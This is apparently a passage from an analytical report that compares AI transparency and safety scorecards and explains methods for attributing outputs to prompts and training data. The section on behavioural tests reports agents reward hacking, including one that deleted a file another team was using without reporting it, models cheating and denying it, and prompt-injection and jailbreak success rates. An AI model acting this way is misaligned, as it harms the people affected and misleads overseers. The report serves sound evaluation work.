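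Meta and OpenAI very probably became less open about their flagship models. IBM and Writer became more open, or at least put more work into their reports. The changes at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are too small to interpret when 91 of the questions are different. None of this supports a claim that the industry's transparency fell by 17 points.

### Comparing groups of companies

Wan and colleagues also compare companies by type. They count a company as business-facing if it sells access to its model through a programming interface but has no consumer app in Google's app store. Their comparison by regulation concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

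| Company | Score | Open weights | Business-facing only | Signed EU code | Wrote own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google | 41 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | No | No | No |
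| Meta | 31 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | 14 | No | No | In part | No |

Every "yes" group has a higher average than its counterpart, but two of the four gaps nearly vanish if IBM is left out:

| Comparison | Averages | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights against closed | 50 and 35 | 15 | 4 |
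| Business-facing against all others | 68 and 29 | 39 | 30 |
| Signed the EU code (including xAI) against not | 45 and 34 | 11 | 4 |
| Own report against the team's | 54 and 25 | 29 | 22 |

The remaining two gaps are hard to separate because all four business-facing companies wrote their own reports. Among the nine others, the three that wrote reports average 36 points and the six that did not average 25. That suggests that writing a report, or being the kind of company that would, adds about 11 points. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, the four business-facing ones average 32 points more than the other three. That lead comes from the business-facing companies other than Amazon, which scores 39, about the same as Google and OpenAI.

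Business customers have a plausible reason to push for disclosure. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and will want to know about its data and tests. Some developers told the team in 2024 that they had taken part because customers asked about transparency. But others said they prefer to inform their customers privately, and one company refused to take part in 2025, saying this sort of transparency doesn't suit enterprise-focused companies. Such a refusal also distorts the comparison. The team wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to omit, but none of them was business-facing, so a secretive consumer company could still get a low score while a secretive business-facing company got none.

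The EU code is very unlikely to have caused its signatories' higher scores, since it came out midway through the 2025 process. More likely, companies with well-developed policies found it easier to sign. Mistral, the only scored company based in the EU, scored lowest among those that signed in full. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the code.

Thirteen companies are too few for statistical controls. Four yes-or-no characteristics make 16 possible combinations, but these companies fall into only eight, four of which contain a single company. Companies that match on all four characteristics still differ widely. Writer scores 72 and Amazon 39, though both are closed, business-facing signatories that wrote their own reports. That 33-point difference is larger than three of the four gaps between groups, so something about a company besides these four characteristics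 clearly matters a great deal.

### Why open weights do not imply open data

A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing how it made them, and others can download and run the model without the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three best-known open developers in the index, each earned only one of the five points for data properties, for disclosing how much data they used. AI21 Labs, which also releases its weights, earned none. Only IBM released the code for training its model.

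Among companies that are not business-facing, open developers have almost no advantage in the total score either. The open developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average 30, and the six closed developers average 28. Across all 13 companies, the median open developer (32) scores below the median closed one (37).

The 2024 results look better for open developers, whose median score was 5.5 points higher than that of closed developers. The clearest exception is Adept, which released the weights of its model, Fuyu-8B, but earned only one of the 32 upstream points. BigCode, which also released its weights, earned all 32. Adept came last that year with 33 points overall, so Wan and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they write that a closed developer scored lowest in every edition.

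### The middling scores of the largest developers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They score between 31 and 46, while scores across all the companies in the index range from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. They also consider whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, and say they know of no evidence that it does.

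Companies with similar totals don't always disclose similar information. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 indicators, compared with about 51 expected by chance given their totals. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned. But Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70 indicators, so its middling score reflects a different mix of disclosures.

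Amazon's history gives the paper's explanation some support. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points and rose to 41 the next year, although the switch to company-written reports must have helped. It was still second to last of 14, and it reached the middle in 2025, with 39 points, only because other companies' scores fell and lower-scoring newcomers joined. Meta and OpenAI fit the explanation less well. Among the six companies with scores in all three editions, they ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second to last in 2025. Both are still above the bottom of the full list, so their fall doesn't contradict the explanation, but it would have fit equally well if they had stayed where they were.

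A simpler explanation is that these companies aren't aiming for any particular rank. Large companies have the staff to write usage policies, privacy policies and documentation, which earn downstream points and which their products need anyway. They also have the most valuable trade secrets and are attractive targets for lawsuits, which discourages upstream disclosure. Together, these would be expected to produce a middling total. Anthropic, for example, earned every point for its acceptable use policy and none for compute. Neither it nor OpenAI earned more than three of the 34 upstream points.

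The reasons companies give mostly support this alternative explanation. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary, and Google refused to disclose its computation partly because of trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues heard another reason in 2024, that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives at large companies may all have to approve a disclosure. Companies have an interest in giving respectable reasons for secrecy, so their statements are weak evidence by themselves. But the alternative explanation also predicts the split between upstream and downstream scores. A company that cared only about its rank would have no reason to prefer upstream or downstream points unless one kind were easier to earn.

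## Scorecards that grade safety practice and model behaviour

A company can do well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index while handling risks badly, because it can earn points by admitting that it lacks a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade companies' safeguards. Their grades are closer to what most people want to know, but they rely much more on opinion. Other organisations test the models instead of reviewing documents.

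### What the reviewers grade

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June. Most of it came from what companies had published, and the rest from news reports, other organisations' safety benchmarks (standardised tests) and a 35-question survey the institute sent to the companies.

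| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, response to incidents, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed humans | D+ |
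| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, policy work | B+ |

Staff file evidence under each indicator in this index, but no rule converts an answer into points. Instead, a reviewer reads the evidence for a whole domain and gives each company one letter grade, weighting the indicators at their own discretion. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

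The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

### From letters to a score

The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic's published letters, in the order of the table above, are C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+:

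(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute's own figure is 2.66, and rounding probably explains the difference. The institute seems to round letter grades down, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C although a C+ is worth 2.3. If it also rounds down within domains, Anthropic's actual average in each domain lies between its letter grade and the next one up, and its overall score could be between 2.55 and 2.90. The same calculation also gives scores that are too low for the other eight companies, as expected if the institute rounds down.

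| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− | No |
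| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | D− | No |

Some changes in letter grade come from tiny differences in score. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by 0.02 points. If all seven reviewers graded one of its domains, about three of them could have prevented the drop by each raising their grade there one step. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, although the published letters alone would put Alibaba ahead.

Comparisons over time are otherwise more reliable here than in the transparency index, whose questions mostly changed in 2025. The institute kept all 35 indicators from its winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. The panel changed somewhat. The winter edition had eight reviewers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), so at least two left, and Trager joined.

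### Information sharing without training data

Companies do better on information sharing than in any other domain. The published letter grades average 1.6 there, against 0.4 for existential safety. But the domain has little in common with the transparency index. Only two of the domain's ten indicators concern technical documents. One covers whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model inside a product), and the other covers whether it publishes a specification of how the model should behave.

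Five more concern voluntary cooperation, such as reporting to a G7 process, signing the EU's code of practice and answering the institute's own survey. One of the five is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The last three cover incident reporting, how openly a company's leaders discuss extreme risks, and its stance on regulation.

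None of the ten is about training data or computation. Anthropic could therefore get a B+, the best grade any company received in any domain, even though it disclosed almost nothing about either, according to the 2025 transparency index. A good grade in this domain doesn't show whether a developer trained its models on a newspaper's articles.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five overall. Answering counts towards the information-sharing grade and lets a company supply evidence that reviewers would otherwise lack. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't show how much answering helps. It is also partly luck, because Z.ai and Alibaba are nearly tied.

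### What judgement can capture

The reviewers' most serious finding is about developers' pledges to pause, on their own if necessary, when their models approach certain levels of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse this change in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Russell complains on the institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

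A binary rule about disclosure would miss most of this. A company that openly replaced a strict pledge with a weak one would presumably keep its point for risk thresholds in the transparency index, since a company earns that point even by disclosing that it has no thresholds. The team could add a question about weakened pledges, but a scorer would still have to judge whether the new wording is weaker.

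Reviewers can also consider whether the companies are sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. These endorsements would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The institute points out that no company has committed to stop first. A company could reasonably reply that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. That argument is a weaker defence of having made the unconditional promise, since the companies had competitors then too.

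It is hard to tell how much the retreat lowered any company's grades. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its safety framework. It also got the highest grade for current harms, although reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". Perhaps the reviewers thought its other practices outweighed these faults, or that its competitors were worse. We can't tell from the published grades, because each reviewer gives a whole domain a single letter. The reviewers' written comments are probably more useful than the letters to anyone deciding what to ask a company next.

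### What judgement costs

With binary rules, as in the transparency index, outsiders can check a score point by point and see how often the scorers agreed. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so another panel could grade the same companies. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or were split between A and F.

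This matters for close results. The real spread of grades isn't public, but suppose for illustration that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the scale. The standard error of a domain average is then 0.7/√5, or about 0.31. Averaging six domains reduces it to about 0.13 if the errors are independent, which would still be several times larger than the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+. The institute could easily reveal the real spread by publishing the reviewers' grades without their names.

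Grades also depend on who sits on the panel. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies partly on their positions on regulation. Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk and calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgements. A panel of industry engineers would very likely have graded more generously, though it would have had its own conflicts of interest.

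The institute's mission shows most clearly in its decision to make existential safety a sixth of the total, although the main governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Leaving the domain out would raise Anthropic from 2.55 to 2.80, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.26 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 2.14, as estimated from the published letter grades, and the order of the nine companies would stay the same. Including it therefore makes the industry look worse without favouring any company, although the institute's mission may also affect grades in the other five domains.

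Expert judgement doesn't help verify companies' claims. The institute states that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that publish little about them. For example, it can't assess how well developers protect their models' weights from theft, an important practice, because companies rarely disclose this.

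Companies have said little in public that would help to test the grades. When the winter edition came out, the Los Angeles Times quoted statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which neither company disputed a particular grade. OpenAI said that safety is "core to how we build and deploy AI", and Google DeepMind described its approach as rigorous and science-led.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

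Some evaluators grade only a company's safety framework, the document describing how it will recognise and respond to a dangerous model. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, ranks these frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. Under its four-part method, a company should identify risks systematically, turn its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, prepare measures for when a model crosses a threshold, and make someone responsible, with independent oversight.

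The Future of Life Institute uses the same four parts as the indicators in its frameworks domain. SaferAI supplied the underlying evidence, and the institute's reviewers did their own grading. If the two organisations reach similar conclusions about a framework, this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both might have missed any document that SaferAI overlooked.

About half a year before the institute's reviewers criticised the weakened pause pledges, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that commitments sometimes weakened over time without clear justification. It also found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions. Anyone can see these faults in the text of the frameworks, but outsiders can hardly tell from published documents whether a company follows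 its framework.

### Testing the models directly

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, collects its own evidence for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. Its researchers wrote 17 benchmarks and run them on new models. By early December, they had published 78 reports on individual models. The tests cover misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, and the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

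*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

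OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Anthropic models cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With 25 scenarios and five repetitions, each model had at least 125 runs, and 0.8% of 125 is one run. The difference between the two OpenAI models is therefore probably too small to be meaningful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than either.

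The ranking changes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An agent that ignores planted instructions may still take shortcuts on its own, so the two rankings need not match.

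For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker's headline figure is the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model may refuse the same request every time, so the true chance over fifty attempts could be higher or lower. iAfrica reports that the tracker found safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

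Gray Swan also collects attacks through public competitions. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

These results have a major advantage over the other scorecards because they don't depend on a developer's honesty about its own tests. Readers do have to trust Gray Swan, because the company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks to check the results.

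### Who pays the tester

Gray Swan sells services to the developers it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers to compare successive versions of a model before release and to measure it against competitors' models. It also offers a test for indirect prompt injection, which is one of the tracker's benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan's competition platform, Arena, among the outside testers that one developer used before release.

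Under the tracker's independence policy, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. That should stop a customer from vetoing a bad result, but the company still has an interest in staying on good terms with its customers, whose fees presumably help pay for the public evaluations. A customer may also gain an advantage even if the scoring is unbiased, since it can practise on similar tests before release.

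Gray Swan's treatment of Nvidia, however, is some evidence of its independence. Gray Swan is releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, yet it still published the embarrassing 94.3% result for Nvidia's model. One such result doesn't prove independence, but a tester that protected its partners would have had good reason to leave it out.

For its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to the organisations that test their models. Gray Swan could similarly mark which developers in the tracker are its customers, so that readers could check whether customers do better than other developers.

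### How far a test predicts behaviour

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than its predecessor. The model also has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. That rate may be genuine, but the people who rely on it will mostly use the model outside tests, where it might behave differently.

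Other testers have found more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the institute tested earlier models on different tasks, and the finding that all five cheated doesn't show how often each model did. Even a model that cheats in 1% of runs has about a 72% chance of cheating at least once in 125 runs.

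FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested safeguards against misuse in four developers' models and announced the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. It found many for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used mostly basic, publicly documented techniques and describes its standard as a minimum, so a model that passed could still fail against a more skilled attacker.

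### One company on several scorecards

Google's results vary the most, which makes it a useful example.

| Scorecard | What the evaluators examined | Google's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosures about Gemini 2.5 | 41 of 100 | 5th of 13 companies |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Safety practices | C (2.01) | 3rd of 9 companies |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | The published framework, using SaferAI's indicators | C | 3rd of 9 companies |
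| Gray Swan, reward hacking | How often agents cheat | 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Behind seven OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| iAfrica on Gray Swan, prompt injection | How often hidden instructions work | 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon | 1st |
| *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* | Resistance to known attacks | Universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Among the weaker two of four models |

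Google's ranks differ partly because the two lists cover different companies. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs rank above Google on transparency, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade them. Among the eight companies on both lists, Google ranks almost the same, second on transparency and third on safety practice.

The behavioural tests also vary because they score individual models, and Google released at least two with very different rates of cheating. A company that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash learns little from the C that the reviewers gave Google as a whole, or from Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to prompt injection. It most needs the result for the model it uses and the kind of failure it is concerned about. A regulator interested in how Google makes decisions would learn more from the evidence behind the C.

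The rule-based index and the expert panel rank the eight companies they share in surprisingly similar orders. The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. This could mean that open companies are also more careful, but the panel mostly sees what companies publish, so a secretive company would get low marks from both even if its practices were good.

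DeepSeek is the clearest exception, ranking fourth of the eight on transparency and seventh on safety practice. It released its model's weights but has published no safety framework, and the panel gave it an overall F.

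## Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Behavioural tests show how often a model fails, but not what led it to a particular answer. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt, or each document in the training data, contributed to an output. A job applicant might want to know whether her name affected a model's rating of her CV, and a newspaper might want to know whether its articles shaped a chatbot's answer.

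### Dividing credit among parts of a prompt

Suppose a prompt can contain two phrases, A and B. A model's score for a certain answer is 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.3 with A only, 0.2 with B only and 0.9 with both. Adding A to the bare prompt raises the score by 0.2, but adding it to a prompt that already contains B raises it by 0.7. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, is the average over every order of adding the phrases:

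A: (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45

B: (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35

For a prompt with n phrases, the share of phrase i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of phrases that leaves out i. |S| is the number of phrases in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when the prompt contains only those phrases. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those phrases come before i, and the second is how much adding i to the set changes the model's score.

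The two shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but they don't show that the phrases work together. In this model, 0.5 of the 0.8 rise appears only when both phrases are present. Suppose another model scores 0.1 with neither phrase, 0.55 with A only, 0.45 with B only and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.45 and 0.35, although each phrase has the same effect whether or not the other is there. Someone who saw only the shares might expect deleting B to lower the first model's score by 0.35, when it would lower it by 0.6.

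Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation, because the number of possible prompts doubles with each phrase and exceeds a million at twenty phrases. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value, therefore usually approximates them.

Gradient methods are cheaper. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed very slightly. A word can't change slightly, so the software varies the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

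share of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here f is the model's score, x is the real input and b is the baseline. These shares also add up to the total change in the score, but computing them requires the model's weights.

### When the shares are no better than guessing

People usually want to know what would happen if an input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the shares alone may not help answer this at all. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When a model just adds up the separate effects of its inputs, a linear method gives each input a share that depends only on that input's own effect.

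For example, suppose two lending models use income as their only input, and each gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, against an average of 50% across all applicants. Completeness requires income's share to be 10 points in both models. Yet a slightly higher income could raise her chance in one model and lower it in the other, depending on the shape of each model's curve near her income.

The theorem makes this general. A user looks at an input's share and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the example. Sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the same for the first. The theorem states that

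specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what a coin toss achieves. The proof works by changing a model far from the example until the share takes any desired value, while its behaviour near the example stays the same. This requires a baseline that includes inputs away from the example and a model flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are.

The theorem describes a worst case that real models might avoid, so it doesn't imply that every share is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, though it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't cover a phrase that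 is only present or absent, but the two-phrase example above shows a similar weakness.

Outsiders can instead query the model many times. A job applicant, for example, can change only the name on her CV and compare the ratings over many runs. In a dispute about bias, this comparison is much better evidence than an attribution score, and it requires only ordinary access to the model.

### Applying attribution to long answers

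Researchers designed these methods largely for classifiers, which produce one score, such as the probability that an X-ray shows disease. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Each token also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer, so a phrase in the prompt may affect the first sentence, which then determines the rest. Giving every token in a 1,000-token prompt a share of the credit for every token in a 450-token answer would produce 450,000 shares. Scoring the answer as a whole avoids this, but that score falls even if the model, without the deleted phrase, would have said the same thing in other words. Deleting phrases can also leave a garbled prompt, and the model may react to the garbling rather than to the missing phrase.

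*TokenShapley* (2025) adapts Shapley values to single tokens of an answer. It stores pieces of text together with the token that followed each one, then looks up the pieces most similar to the text before the token in question. The lookup's simple structure lets the software calculate exact Shapley values without random sampling. But these values describe the lookup, which only stands in for the language model, so an outsider would still need evidence that the model relies on the same text. Other researchers have the model cite its own sources, but those citations may not be accurate.

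### Estimating the influence of a training document

The most direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to train the model again without it, which nobody can afford to do for every document in a large corpus. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the output being traced, and L is the model's error on a text. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the error on the document would change with each weight, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights move. The formula estimates how removing the document would shift the weights and how that shift would change the error on the output. A positive score means removing the document would make the output less likely.

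For a model with 70 billion weights, H would contain about 5 × 10²¹ numbers, so every practical method approximates it. The simplest method ignores H and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a more elaborate method, approximates H layer by layer.

The theory has problems even without approximations. It assumes that training reached the lowest possible error, but developers usually stop earlier. It also estimates the effect of removing only one document at a time. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing all fifty would keep the model from learning the fact. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which checked its scores by training 270 small models with different groups of text removed, acknowledges that influence functions may miss this redundancy.

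The models that researchers study also differ from the products people use. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It analysed models before their final training as assistants, so its results concern how a response became possible, not why the finished assistant produced it.

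### How accurate the estimates are

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. More recent tests help explain why. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a full corpus, then trained matching models without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the items that the full model had learned and the reduced model had not. A good method should rank the removed sentences among the most influential for those items.

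Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 35% did for facts. With K-FAC on models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

Weaknesses in the methods only partly explain these low figures. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, from around 20%, so much of that accuracy must have come from indirect evidence. A sentence may have helped a model predict a fact without stating it.

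Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by training a model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from their documents. An influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had fifty. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, declined less, from 70% to 45%, as the number of documents rose.

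This happens partly because standard training error gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. The gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth, and that token may be the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, the share of correct documents found rose from 1% to 100%. Natural text is messier, but removing the factor also improved results on an outside benchmark.

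A plain word search often does as well or better. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It performed strongly on the invented facts because they contained unusual names. When Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, replaced names in the documents to break the overlap in wording, BM25 found 31% of the supporting documents in its top fifty on an 8-billion-parameter model, against 63% for the best gradient method. The wording usually overlaps in a copying dispute, so a word search is the sensible place to start.

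The computation required depends heavily on how much text an analyst has to score. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, although their largest corpus had only 5.6 billion tokens and they scored a sample of it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training origins of components inside a model, reports 80 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Jiao and colleagues couldn't scale EK-FAC to 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) extends a related approach to 32 billion, but on the much smaller data used for fine-tuning. A few hundred GPU-hours is cheap by the standards of litigation, but scoring trillions of tokens would cost far more.

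### Searching the whole corpus with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace avoids gradients altogether. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built it for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the largest corpus that Sindlinger and colleagues used. It works in five steps:

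1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest tokens, about 23 for an answer of average length.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the prompt and answer as the query.

The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The main steps took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of 458 tokens, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no GPUs.

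Exact matching misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, but failed to find the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name split the passage into short fragments that also appeared in many other programs.

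### Appearing in the data and causing the output

A match in OLMoTrace shows that a text appears in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume it did. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found several documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from documents that worded it differently, so removing one probably wouldn't change the output.

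A model can also reproduce a text it never saw in that form. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a numbered list of American presidents and a calendar of December dates. Anyone who knows the pattern can continue such a text, so a model's reproducing it doesn't prove that the text was in the training data.

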